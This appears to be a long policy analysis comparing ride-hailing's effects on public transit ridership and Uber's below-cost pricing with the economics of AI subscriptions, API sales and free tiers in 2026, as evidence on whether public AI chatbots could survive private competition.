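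However, more detailed work on San Francisco gives a similar figure. Between 2010 and 2015 the city's population grew by 7.5% and its jobs by a quarter, and its transit agency, Muni, ran 11% more bus miles. This growth should have brought many more passengers, but weekday bus trips rose by only 0.3%, from 486,000 to 488,000. A statistical model that compares small zones of the city at different times of day estimates that ride-hailing reduced bus ridership by 8.6%. A second model, which tracks the whole bus system month by month, estimates a 10.8% loss. The loss was greatest downtown, where ride-hailing trips were most common. There was no clear effect on Muni's light rail.

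In a later national study, *Why has public transit ridership declined in the United States?* (2022), Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues examined 215 metropolitan areas between 2012 and 2018, when bus ridership fell by 15% and rail ridership by 3%. They attribute a 10% loss of bus riders to ride-hailing, more than to any other cause. The National Academies' *Recent Decline in Public Transportation Ridership* (2022) gives a fuller account of the same project. This report leaves out New York, which has 40% of the country's transit ridership and had been gaining passengers, and groups the other areas by how much they spend on running transit. The table shows how much each cause raised or lowered ridership over the six years.

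| Cause | Bus, high spending | Bus, medium | Bus, low | Rail, high spending | Rail, medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of service | +2.6% | +4.9% | +4.0% | +10.0% | +17.9% |
| Fares | −0.3% | −0.3% | −4.0% | −2.7% | −0.9% |
| Population, jobs and density | +1.4% | +1.5% | +1.0% | +1.4% | +1.2% |
| Petrol prices | −3.4% | −3.8% | −3.9% | −3.7% | −3.9% |
| Incomes, car ownership, home working | −1.7% | −1.8% | −1.5% | −1.8% | −2.3% |
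| Ride-hailing | −10.2% | −11.8% | −9.8% | +1.3% | −9.7% |
| Shared bicycles and scooters | −2.7% | −2.1% | −0.8% | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Unexplained | +0.1% | −2.4% | +0.4% | −4.2% | −5.4% |
| Actual change | −14.4% | −15.8% | −14.6% | −2.9% | −5.9% |

The small gain for rail in the high-spending areas could be chance. Trains there may have held up because they bypass traffic and serve longer trips that would be expensive by Uber, advantages that buses lack. Erhardt told Streetsblog that people who switch to ride-hailing also add to congestion, which slows the buses. So Uber probably made the public service worse as well as taking some of its passengers.

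The national estimates have two weaknesses. First, they measure ride-hailing by the number of years since it arrived, not by the number of trips. If some other problem for buses steadily worsened over the same years and the researchers had no data on it, the model would count its effect as part of ride-hailing's. Second, the researchers tried more than 100 versions of the model before settling on one, which makes a strong result more likely to arise by chance. The zone-by-zone estimate for San Francisco is reassuring on the first point, because it uses the locations of actual ride-hailing trips and is nearly the same.

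Erhardt worked on both multi-city studies, so they aren't independent. But Babar and Burtch also found a significant fall in city bus use in *Examining the Heterogeneous Impact of Ride-Hailing Services on Public Transit Use* (2020), which used the fact that ride-hailing arrived in different places at different times. They also found gains for some other kinds of transit.

### One railway, hour by hour

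Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) is a railway that connects San Francisco with its airport and the cities across the bay. For *Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?*, Grant and Sturgeon (2024) obtained BART's hourly passenger counts from 2009 to 2018 for 1,892 station-to-station routes, a total of 137 million observations. Ridership grew until early 2014 and then declined.

Grant and Sturgeon looked first at conditions that might tempt a passenger into a car. Once Uber and Lyft were available, BART lost more passengers than before in hours when the highways were clear. But when traffic slowed to below about 50 miles an hour, more people took the train than in the years before ride-hailing. About one in 100 people who commuted in by train began to take a car home. Most of these changes were temporary. Grant and Sturgeon estimate that about 80% of the passengers who left because of weather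 or traffic came back.

For the long run they compared the trend in ridership before and after ride-hailing arrived, allowing for population, jobs, petrol prices and weather, and found losses of 9.8% to 10.7%. The losses differed by type of trip:

- 17.4% for leisure trips at night
- 10.5% for trips to and from San Francisco airport
- 9.4% for morning commuters
- 8.7% for leisure trips by day
- 6.7% for evening commuters

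Grant and Sturgeon call the commuter losses modest, but 9.4% is not far below the average. The pattern is still what one would expect if ride-hailing were the cause. Late-night trains are infrequent and a suitcase is awkward on any train, whereas commuters make the same trip every day and would feel the extra cost of ride-hailing.

The paper describes these losses as "year over year", but they can't have compounded at that rate, because BART would have lost nearly half its passengers if ridership had fallen 10% a year for six years. The paper's chart shows ridership at the end of the period 60,000 to 85,000 trips a day below the earlier trend, on a railway that averaged about 310,000. The paper also estimates that ridership in 2019 would have been 11% to 21% higher without ride-hailing. These cumulative figures are safer to use, although they assume that the growth of 2011 to 2014, when the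 economy was recovering from a recession, would have continued.

The long-run estimate also has no comparison city, so something other than ride-hailing could have pushed ridership down after 2014. Grant and Sturgeon reply that population, employment and air travel were all rising, that BART had made few cuts to its timetable, and that ridership fell below BART's own forecasts. Those are good reasons to think ride-hailing explains much of the decline, but they don't prove it explains all of it.

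### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how to weight transit agencies. The 5% gain is an average in which a small suburban bus company counts as much as the New York subway. Suppose an agency with 50,000 trips a month gains 6% and one with a million loses 2.1%. The average change is a gain of about 2%, but the two agencies together lose 18,000 trips a month. When Hall and colleagues weighted agencies by ridership, they estimated that Uber's arrival reduced ridership by 0.8%, too small a change to distinguish from zero. So even the study most favourable to Uber doesn't show that Uber increased the total number of transit trips.

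The studies also followed cities for different lengths of time. Hall and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2015, when many areas had had UberX for only a year or two. The steepest fall in ridership came between 2014 and 2018. Studies with more years of data tend to find larger losses. Diao and co-authors (2021), for example, estimated a 16% fall after four years.

Lyft's arrival may have mattered as well. Nelson and Sadowsky (2018), whose work Grant and Sturgeon summarise, found that UberX at first increased transit ridership, but that ride-hailing became a substitute for transit once Lyft entered the same city. They attribute the change to lower fares caused by competition between the two companies. If they are right, a study that measures the effect only from Uber's arrival combines a period of gains with a period of losses.

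Google searches are an imperfect measure of how much people use Uber. Hall and colleagues compared them with driver numbers that Uber supplied for 16 areas and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But their method relies on changes in searches, and the correlation between those and changes in driver numbers was only 0.29. Searches may also increase because a city centre is becoming livelier, which would put more people on trains too.

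Economists have since found another problem with the standard method. When cities get Uber at different times, the method partly compares cities that are just getting it with cities that already have it. If the early cities are still losing riders, the later ones seem to be doing better than they are, so the method understates the loss. *Ride or Die* (Wichman 2024), a work in progress, uses both the traditional method and newer ones designed for staggered arrivals. It reports a notable decline in ridership in cities where ride-hailing launched earlier.

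This evidence favours the studies that found buses lost riders. The evidence for rail is less settled, because BART seems to have lost many passengers while the large rail systems as a group did not.

### When the public service improves

Transit agencies already had millions of passengers when Uber arrived, but a public chatbot has to win users from private services they already know. The most relevant evidence is therefore what happens to Uber when a city opens new transit.

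*Uber versus Trains?* (Gonzalez-Navarro, Hall, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) used Uber's own trip records to study 650 new railway stations in 55 cities across 35 countries. It compared Uber trips close to each station with trips just over a kilometre away, in the six months before and after the station opened. Within 100 metres of the station, Uber trips rose by 48% and became shorter, as expected if passengers were using Uber to reach the train. A few hundred metres further out, where people could easily walk to the station, trips fell by about 2%. Because this outer zone is much larger, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

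The team then followed people who already made regular trips near the station, most of whom probably lived or worked there. They took fewer Uber trips in the neighbourhood and slightly more elsewhere in the city, perhaps because someone who leaves the car at home needs another way to get around during the day. Their total use of Uber fell modestly. Gonzalez-Navarro and colleagues conclude that trains and Uber are substitutes overall, although some people also take Uber to the trains.

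In the same study, Uber trips hardly changed after 378 openings of trams and other lines that run in ordinary traffic. A new railway can be faster than a car when traffic is heavy, but a tram stuck in the same traffic usually isn't. Similarly, a public chatbot that gives worse answers than ChatGPT at the same price would need to be clearly better at something its users care about, as Apertus may be for people who write in Swiss German.

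Transit has also done better in some countries where Uber operates. *The Truth About Why U.S. Transit Ridership Cratered*, published by the High Speed Rail Alliance, a group that campaigns for trains, cites Urban Institute figures that ridership in France's large urban areas rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024. In the United States it fell by 23% between 2019 and 2024. The French figures show that a public service can grow alongside a private competitor, although ride-hailing may still have taken passengers and slowed that growth.

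### Passengers paid more to leave

Uber attracted transit passengers even though it cost more, at least for people travelling alone. Grant and Sturgeon report that on a weekday afternoon in 2017, a trip from downtown San Francisco to the airport cost $8.95 on BART and about $29.73 on UberX. From downtown Berkeley, the fares were $9.55 and about $47.92. Uber also cost much more on short trips. Hall and colleagues put the median minimum Uber fare at $5 and the average transit fare at about $1. Riders with a monthly transit pass paid nothing extra for another ride.

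Passengers who switched were therefore paying three to five times as much on these airport routes for a car that came to the door and usually arrived sooner. UberX could be cheaper for groups. Four friends going from downtown to the airport would have paid $35.80 by BART, which was more than the UberX fare. But ride-hailing cars in San Francisco carried only 1.66 passengers on average, and at that occupancy the fare was about $18 each.

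The subsidy probably still mattered. Taxis had offered much the same door-to-door service for decades, but UberX cost 20% to 30% less than a taxi at a time when investors were covering Uber's losses. More people who would otherwise have taken the bus could therefore afford a car ride. Nelson and Sadowsky's finding about Lyft fits this explanation, since transit began losing riders when fares fell. But these studies don't separate the effect of low fares from that of the app, which let people summon a car in minutes and watch it approach. Some passengers would have left transit even at an unsubsidised price.

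Most ride-hailing customers didn't come from transit. Batur, Asmussen and colleagues analysed a 2019 survey of 1,336 ride-hailing users in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Tampa, where most people drive, in *Assessing the Impact of Ridehailing Service Use on Bus Ridership*. Of these users, 18.5% took the bus less because of ride-hailing, 4.2% took it more and 77.3% reported no change. In surveys elsewhere, typically 10% to 40% of passengers said they would have made their last trip by transit if ride-hailing had not existed. The rest would have driven, taken a taxi, travelled some other way or stayed at home.

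Public transit remained several dollars cheaper per trip than ride-hailing, which helped it keep passengers who couldn't or wouldn't pay for convenience. Public AI lacks this protection while its private rivals are also free. If people will pay three times the price for a more convenient ride, many will surely choose a better chatbot that costs them nothing.

Public AI also has less to gain from its rivals than transit did. Uber brought passengers to stations partly because going all the way by car was expensive, but someone with a free and capable chatbot has no such reason to use a public one as well. Software developers are more like the rail passengers because they pay for each request, so they might send difficult work to an expensive private model and routine work to a cheap public one.

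### Why transit kept running

American transit agencies expanded service while they were losing riders to Uber. According to the National Academies, bus mileage rose between 2012 and 2018 by 4% in high-spending areas, 12% in medium-spending areas and 9% in low-spending areas, and rail mileage rose by 12% to 23%. With ridership falling as mileage rose, buses carried 18% to 25% fewer passengers per mile.

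That was a poor return on the money, but it is evidence against the third step of the displacement argument, in which legislators cut the budget of a service that is losing users. For at least six years, legislators mostly funded more service. Service might have grown even faster if the new buses had been full.

Fares are typically below the average cost of a ride, as Hall and colleagues note, and transit agencies could carry on because public money already made up the difference. The larger the share of costs that fares cover, the more an agency suffers when passengers leave.

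Grant and Sturgeon project that without ride-hailing, BART would have collected $536 million to $582 million in fares in 2018, and estimate that its actual fare income was 10.3% to 17.4% lower. That implies actual fare income of about $481 million, or 52% of BART's $920.6 million operating budget, and a loss to ride-hailing of $55 million to $101 million a year, or 6% to 11% of the budget. A separate calculation in the same paper, which adds $22.1 million for each year of ride-hailing, puts the loss at $132.7 million by 2018. Any of these losses would be serious, but much smaller than BART's income from sources other than fares.

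The pandemic was a greater threat, and federal money again kept the service going. By May 2025 about $70 billion in pandemic relief was running out. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the largest systems had a combined deficit of $6 billion and that cities from New York to San Francisco faced route cuts and higher fares. It described the danger as a "death spiral", in which cuts drive away passengers and the lost fares lead to more cuts. The displacement argument describes a very similar loop. But the industry figures the newspaper interviewed blamed inflation, crime, remote work, the end of the relief money and the Trump administration's frugality. They did not name ride-hailing, although the fares that agencies had already lost to it must have made the deficits worse.

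A free public AI service has no user fees to lose, but South Korea's planned chatbot will be more exposed to lost revenue once state support ends in 2030. If its operators turn to subscriptions or advertising, they will lose money with every user who leaves, as BART did, but they won't have BART's other funding to fall back on.

Transit also has passengers who can't easily leave. Hall and colleagues point out that many riders in smaller cities can't afford a car and are unlikely to switch to Uber. They still need the bus after better-off passengers have gone, which gives legislators a reason to keep it running. Few people will depend on a public chatbot this way while good private ones are free. Public offices with sensitive documents, such as Ticino's, come closest, but there are far fewer of them than bus passengers.

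## Whether ride-hailing fares were below cost and rose later

Uber's fares did not cover its total costs for most of the 2010s, and they have since risen much faster than inflation. The company now makes a profit. It is harder to tell whether passengers pay more than they would in a competitive market, because the cost of providing a ride has also changed.

### How venture predation works

In ordinary predatory pricing, a large company sells below cost until its rivals leave, then recovers its losses by charging more than a competitive market would allow. From the 1950s, economists at the University of Chicago doubted that a rational company would try this. The company with the most customers loses the most money while prices are low, and when it raises prices, old rivals can return or new ones can start.

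Wansley and Weinstein (2023) argue in *Venture Predation* that start-up investors can get round this problem with a three-step strategy.

1. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, give a start-up enough cash to survive years of losses.
2. The start-up prices below cost, wins customers and drives out its rivals.
3. Once it dominates the market, the early investors and often the founders sell their shares to people who believe the company will recoup its losses.

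The early investors can profit without recoupment, as long as later buyers think it is possible. If later investors see a one-in-five chance that a company will become a monopoly worth $200 billion, and expect it to be worth nothing otherwise, they could reasonably value it at $40 billion. Someone who bought shares when the company was worth $100 million could then sell them for hundreds of times the purchase price, even though the company will probably never recoup its losses.

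Venture funds have good reasons to favour pricing below cost. A fund typically lasts ten years, which leaves five or six between buying shares and selling them. Most of its companies fail or grow slowly, so one or two have to grow enormously. Cutting prices is a faster and surer way to grow than inventing a better product. Start-ups also don't have to publish their accounts, so rivals and their lenders may mistake a subsidised price for a sign of lower costs and give up.

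Benchmark, a venture capital firm, invested $9 million in Uber in 2011 and made about $5.8 billion. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick sold $1.4 billion of shares before the company's stock market listing. Both profited years before Uber made an operating profit. A public competitor therefore can't assume that investors will avoid a market just because a monopoly there is unlikely.

### Uber's losses

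Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors before its shares were listed in May 2019. Using the listing documents, Wansley and Weinstein report that its annual operating loss grew from $644 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2015 and peaked at $4.1 billion in 2017, with losses of about $3 billion in both 2016 and 2018. The five-year total was about $12 billion. Cheap rides did not account for all of it, since Uber also spent more than $2.5 billion on self-driving cars before abandoning them. The accounts show that Uber's total costs exceeded its income, but not how much it lost on a typical trip.

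Some trips lost money. Uber acknowledged in the same documents that passenger discounts and driver bonuses could produce "a negative margin", but said it would generally match its competitors' offers anyway. In 2014 it advertised that a 25% price cut had made UberX half the price of a taxi.

But some of the reduction in fares came from greater efficiency rather than investors' money. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied UberX in 36 American cities between June 2014 and January 2017, when Uber twice cut its standard fares sharply. Drivers' hourly earnings, before their own costs, hardly changed in the long run. Lower fares brought more passengers, so drivers spent less time waiting. A driver who carries passengers for 60% of each hour instead of 50% can charge a sixth less per trip and earn the same. Two of the three economists worked for Uber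 and owned its shares, but the mechanism is plausible. The subsidy may have helped to create this efficiency by attracting passengers.

Ride-hailing grew quickly at these prices. In New York, the share of all taxi and ride-hailing trips taken through Uber, Lyft and smaller apps rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Uber's share of American ride-hailing fell from over 90% in early 2015 to about 75% in 2023, partly because customers switched to Lyft after a series of scandals at Uber.

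Before Uber's listing, its executives told investors they expected an adjusted profit margin of 25% once "competitive pressures" subsided. This is close to what the displacement argument predicts. But Uber did not report an operating profit until the second quarter of 2023.

### Other explanations for Uber's growth

Wansley and Weinstein conclude that Uber's app and business model gave it no lasting advantage. The app meant that passengers no longer had to phone a dispatcher or hail a taxi in the street, but Lyft and some taxi companies soon had similar apps. Uber also ignored taxi regulations, until most places wrote new rules that any company could operate under. And it left drivers to buy and maintain their own cars, which is probably less efficient than running a fleet that gets bulk discounts.

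That explains why Uber couldn't get rid of Lyft, but not why passengers preferred both companies to taxis and buses. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026), a review, cites an estimate that passengers got $1.60 of benefit beyond the fare for every dollar they spent on UberX. If that is right, many of them would have paid considerably more. The subsidy probably attracted more price-sensitive passengers and made the industry grow faster, but a smaller Uber could have attracted plenty of people at fares that covered its costs.

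Network effects offer a more innocent explanation for the early losses. Passengers want an app with many drivers, and drivers want one with many passengers, so a new company may have to subsidise both until enough of them have joined. Wansley and Weinstein accept this, but say that Uber continued the subsidies long after it had enough of both. They argue that Uber had little choice, because drivers and passengers could easily use Lyft instead.

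Passengers are less willing to switch than this implies. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* (2026) summarises a study of New York by Fossett, Luca and Xu. Uber's and Lyft's prices for identical trips differed by $3.50 on average, or about 14% of the fare, yet only 16% of the people who opened one of the apps on a given day also opened the other. When passengers don't compare prices, both companies have some room to raise them, so it is more plausible than Wansley and Weinstein thought that the companies could recoup their early losses.

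Wansley and Weinstein also reject the possible defence that Uber never meant to drive anyone out. They argue that it kept its prices low for years and aimed at particular rivals. Its employees created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying nearby drivers, and it offered bonuses to drivers who worked for both companies. This is good evidence of a campaign against Lyft, but Wansley and Weinstein offer nothing similar about public transit. Intent matters in a predatory pricing case, but a bus company loses the same fares whether or not Uber meant to take them.

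### How far fares rose

Wansley and Weinstein cite a CNBC report that the price of an Uber or Lyft ride rose 92% from January 2018 to July 2021. CNBC attributed the rise to a shortage of drivers. When drivers are scarce, a company has to pay them more and will charge passengers more, whether or not it has competitors. A comparison that ends during the shortage therefore probably overstates the lasting increase.

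Chicago publishes records of individual ride-hailing trips, which allow a longer comparison. Slee (2025), in *Some questions about Uber's "upfront" pricing*, found that the average fare stayed at about $11.40 in 2019 and 2020, then averaged $17.50 from 2021 to August 2024. The increase lasted more than three years, so a temporary shortage can't fully explain it. The average fare rose by just over 50%, but trips also became 7% longer, so the fare per mile rose by about 44%. American consumer prices were on average about 14% higher in the later period, so the real increase per mile was about a quarter. The figures are approximate because Slee used one Thursday from every other month and the city's records cover all ride-hailing companies.

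Fares were still rising in 2025. Shibu (2026), in *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year*, reports that the average Uber or Lyft fare rose by 9.6%, from $21.58 at the end of 2024 to $23.66 in December 2025. The data come from Gridwise, an analytics company that uses drivers' trip records. Uber objected that the data cover only "a very small fraction" of workers.

Passengers have also been choosing more expensive kinds of ride. According to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026), premium services grew from 14% of Uber trips to 20% in two years. That raises the average fare even if no individual price changes. But the median Uber fare, which a few expensive trips affect much less, also rose 10.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

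### Where the extra money went

Chemello (2026) writes in *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, attributed the fare increases in 2023 to inflation and the need to pay drivers more. Fares had by then reportedly risen by about 83%, four times as fast as consumer prices, so general inflation would explain only about a quarter of the rise. Uber has also cited insurance costs.

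Gridwise's figures show roughly how the latest increase was divided. The 2025 amounts in this table are worked back from the growth rates Gridwise reports.

| Uber, average per trip | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fare | $22.63 | $24.62 | +$1.99 |
| Uber's fee | $4.65 | $5.30 | +$0.65 |
| Everything else, mainly driver pay and insurance | $17.98 | $19.32 | +$1.34 |

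About a third of the increase went to Uber. Most of the rest probably went to drivers, whose average pay per trip across the industry rose by 7.6%. In 2025, their pay per trip had risen by only 3.6%, while the companies' fees had risen by about 33%.

Insurance is unlikely to explain the latest increase, since Gridwise found that the insurance cost per trip fell by more than 5% in the year to early 2026. It may have mattered more in earlier years and in some states. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for drivers, reports Representative Vince Fong's claim that insurance accounts for about a third of a fare in California and nearly half of one in Los Angeles. Fong was defending a measure to limit the companies' liability to injured passengers, so he had a reason to emphasise the cost.

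Minimum pay rules can raise fares too, and Uber blames them for its high prices in Seattle. But *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), an analysis of tax data on more than 1.4 million trips, found that the amount Uber kept per trip had also risen by 2024, from $4.69 in 2019.

Estimates of Uber's take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, range from about a fifth to more than half. Uber says it kept 21% on average in the third quarter of 2025. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), by NELP, a group that campaigns for workers, gives 42%, up from 32% before Uber began setting the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips. According to The Rideshare Guy, his records covered about 50,000 trips over nine years but came from only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa.

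Much of the disagreement about Uber's share of fares seems to be about what to count. In Gridwise's data, Uber's fee is 22% of the average fare, almost exactly the figure Uber gives. But if Uber's share means everything the passenger pays that the driver doesn't receive, it is 36% in the same data, though this is approximate because Gridwise's figure for driver pay includes Lyft. The difference between the two percentages is presumably mostly insurance and taxes, which make the ride more expensive but don't add to Uber's profit.

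*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study of 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, shows how Uber could earn more without raising its average share of fares. The drivers had used data protection law to get their records from Uber. Before 2023, Uber kept a fixed 25% of each fare. After it started pricing each trip individually, its median share rose to 29% but the mean stayed at 25%.

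Binns and colleagues found that Uber took larger shares of more expensive trips, which brings in more than a fixed rate with the same average. For example, if one trip costs £10 and another £40, a fixed 25% gives Uber £12.50. Taking 10% of the cheaper trip and 40% of the more expensive one also averages 25%, but gives Uber £17. The amount Uber kept per hour that a driver was on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. They don't report adjusting that figure for inflation, which was high in Britain at the time, so the real gain was smaller. Drivers' hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after adjusting for inflation.

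The drivers had volunteered through an organisation that represents gig workers, so they may have had more complaints about Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of the new pricing on pay from the effects of changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers.

Individual pricing is also some of the best evidence of market power. Consumer Reports compared the prices different people saw for the same trips and found a median gap of 42.4% between the highest and lowest price groups. Discounts explain some of this, but a company with close competitors would struggle to charge some customers so much more than others. Uber evidently has some control over its prices, but we can't infer from this gap how far its average fare is above a competitive one.

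### Whether the displacement argument came true

Many rivals left, as the displacement argument predicts. Several large taxi companies went bankrupt, and smaller apps such as Sidecar and Juno closed. But Lyft survived, and in 2022 Uber agreed to let passengers in New York book some taxis through its app. Waymo, Google's self-driving taxi service, has since entered the market. Hall reports that it was providing more than 250,000 rides a week by May 2025, although it charged 31% to 41% more than Uber or Lyft. The Chicago economists were right that rivals can enter a market after others have left, but this one had the backing of one of the world's richest companies.

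It is less clear whether prices then rose above a competitive level. In 2023 Wansley and Weinstein conceded that they couldn't show passengers were paying more than a competitive price, though they thought some might be. Uber's profits since then make this more likely, but a company in a competitive market also has to make some profit.

Gridwise's data put a rough limit on how much a nonprofit app could save passengers. If the app paid drivers and insurers as much as Uber does and cost nothing to run, its average fare would be $19.32 instead of $24.62, a saving of 22%. A real nonprofit would save passengers less, because it would have to pay for staff, computers and customer support. Most of today's fare therefore pays for the ride itself, and the subsidised prices of the 2010s could not have lasted even with strong competition.

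Uber may have much more power over prices on some trips than on others. Slee found that in June 2024 fares from central Chicago and the city's two airports were well above what their distance and duration would predict. Both airports have direct trains to downtown, so the public alternative doesn't seem to have kept ride-hailing fares down. The high fares may have other causes, such as the time drivers spend queueing at airports. Still, they are a reason for caution about the counterweight answer, which relies on a public service to restrain private prices.

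There is little direct evidence on whether passengers went back to transit when ride-hailing fares rose. In Gridwise's January 2026 survey of 1,000 ride-hailing and delivery customers, 60.4% said higher prices had made them use the apps less, but Uber and Lyft both continued to grow. American transit ridership in 2024 was still far below its 2019 level after several years of higher ride-hailing fares, so any passengers who returned were too few to make up for other losses. Remote work and the pandemic make it impossible to isolate the effect of Uber's prices on ridership.

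It is also uncertain how many passengers transit had to win back. Hall cites a 2026 analysis that combined many studies and found that ride-hailing's average effect on transit was close to zero, with estimates from a 39% loss to a 146% gain. An average over such different places and methods doesn't overturn the better evidence that American buses lost about a tenth of their trips, but it is a reason not to apply that figure everywhere.

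Studies of ride-hailing taxes give a better idea of who might return to transit. Hall's review finds that passengers, not drivers, pay most of these taxes, and that passengers cut back more where they have other ways to travel. In neighbourhoods with poor transit and few cars, most people keep using ride-hailing and pay the higher price. Transit is therefore most likely to regain passengers where it still offers good service.

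Wansley and Weinstein suggest that cheap Uber rides may have made investing in transit seem less worthwhile to local governments. They give no example, and American transit agencies generally expanded service while losing riders. But a city that had cut its buses because Uber was cheap would have had little to offer passengers once Uber's fares rose. Similarly, if ChatGPT became expensive, a public chatbot could benefit only if it was still running and good enough to use.

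## Whether AI services are sold below cost in 2026

AI companies lose money on their heaviest subscribers and probably on many free users, but they seem to earn a good margin on most sales to software developers. Anthropic's revenue nearly covered all its costs, including training, in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs in 2025.

### Subscriptions

Most consumers and small businesses that pay for AI buy a monthly plan, usually for $20 to $200. Subscribers pay the same however much they use, up to the plan's limit. Software developers instead pay the API price, a listed rate per million tokens, which are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

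In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long programming tasks on each plan until it reached the plan's limit. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that a $200 OpenAI plan provided up to $14,000 of use at API prices, and a $200 Anthropic plan provided about $8,000.

Those figures are retail prices, and the computing costs the companies much less. SemiAnalysis calculated that OpenAI starts to lose money on a $200 subscriber who uses more than 5.7% of the allowance, and Anthropic on one who uses more than 10%. These thresholds imply a 75% margin on API sales, so each dollar of use at API prices costs the company 25 cents in computing. At that rate, a subscriber who used the full allowance would cost OpenAI $3,500 and Anthropic $2,000, and the $200 fee would cover 5.7% of OpenAI's cost and 10% of Anthropic's.

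The thresholds move a long way if the margin is different.

| Assumed API margin | OpenAI: cost of full use | OpenAI: loses money above | Anthropic: cost of full use | Anthropic: loses money above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $7,000 | 2.9% of allowance | $4,000 | 5% of allowance |
| 75% | $3,500 | 5.7% | $2,000 | 10% |
| 85% | $2,100 | 9.5% | $1,200 | 16.7% |

The highest margin in the table comes from Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That margin must exclude some of Anthropic's computing costs, because the company's total computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

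A subscriber can pass these thresholds without trying to. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated the API price of a month of programming on two $100 plans, one from each company. The total was $2,180, which would cost the companies about $545 to provide at a 75% margin. They would have needed a 91% margin to break even on the $200 in subscription fees. Willison calls this level of use moderately heavy.

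Light users make up for some of these losses. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use more than 40% of its inference computing. However, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based largely on Anthropic's share-listing documents, puts subscriptions at $6.9 billion, or 21% of revenue, for the first nine months of 2026.

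Whether subscriptions covered their computing costs depends largely on which estimate is right. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on all computing in those nine months. If subscribers used 40% of the inference, the $6.9 billion they paid under the 21% estimate would have covered their share unless inference took up more than 92% of the computing bill, which would leave very little for training. At 10% of revenue, subscriptions would have lost money if inference exceeded 44% of the bill, which is quite likely. However, the two estimates may not cover the same customers. If the 21% includes business accounts that SemiAnalysis left out, the 40% is too low, because those accounts used computing too. Anthropic's subscriptions as a group may therefore have made or lost money.

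Losing money on some subscribers can still make sense as marketing. Megalaa and colleagues say that OpenAI won many programmers over to Codex, its coding tool, partly by resetting their usage limits early. Anthropic then repeatedly had to abandon plans to tighten its own limits.

SemiAnalysis tested the plans again in October, and the top ones gave much less than the June maximum. A $200 OpenAI plan ran out after about $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra use at API prices, according to a newsletter post on the results (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). If OpenAI's margin on API prices were 75%, it would lose money on subscribers who used more than 28% of that allowance, or more than 14% if the margin were 50%. Anthropic's $200 plan provided $2,485 of its best model, Claude Fable 5.1, but subscribers could spend only half their allowance on it. If the other half cost as much to supply, Anthropic would lose money on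 subscribers who used more than 16% of the full allowance at a 75% margin, or more than 8% at a 50% margin.

Part of the fall at OpenAI was deliberate. The company halved the allowance on its $200 plan in the autumn, immediately for new subscribers and from 29 October for existing ones. The rest is hard to interpret because the two tests used different models, and a plan's value can vary widely with the model and the task. Anthropic's plans still gave about five times as much as OpenAI's with the mid-priced models that both companies intend for everyday work.

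A plan's value at API prices can also fall when the plan itself has not changed. When OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-6.1 Sol, the Sol allowance in its plans was worth fewer dollars at API prices, although subscribers got as many tokens as before and OpenAI spent as much to supply them. The gap between plan prices and API prices is therefore a poor measure of the subsidy, and the break-even calculation is only as accurate as the assumed margin.

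Subscribers may not notice when the real price goes up, because they see only the percentage of their allowance they have used. *OpenAI宣布GPT-6提速50%，额度却被锤只有Claude的1/5*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that one of three identical accounts in the October test had an allowance about 20% smaller than the others. The provider confirmed that it had put the account in a small trial.

### API sales

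API customers pay for every request, so heavy use doesn't turn a profitable customer into an unprofitable one. Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Sonnet 5.5, and five times as much for Fable 5.1. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic can't have been losing money on its average query in 2025, because its margin was positive. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from early 2026, puts that margin at about 40%, up from −94% in 2024. The same article claims that an AI company is "effectively losing money" whenever someone sends a complex query, which may have been true for Anthropic of very long queries sent by subscribers.

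Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are stronger evidence. Its revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing, including training. By either estimate of the subscription share, API customers paid much more per unit of computing than subscribers, so they must have paid more than the company average. Their payments almost certainly covered the cost of the computing they used.

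Costs are falling too. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* says new chips can produce 30 times as many tokens per second on advanced models as chips from a year earlier. The same price can therefore be below cost one year and profitable the next.

### Free tiers

A company loses money on every request from a free user unless advertising or a later subscription covers the cost. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and Willison notes that only 50 million were paying consumer subscribers.

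The loss on each free user may still be small. Suppose someone asks 100 short questions a month, and the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 for each one. That would cost 70 cents at Sonnet 5.5's API prices. If the computing costs a quarter of that, the company would spend about 18 cents a month on this user, or $2.1 billion a year on a billion such users. Long conversations cost more because the model rereads earlier messages, and smaller models cost less.

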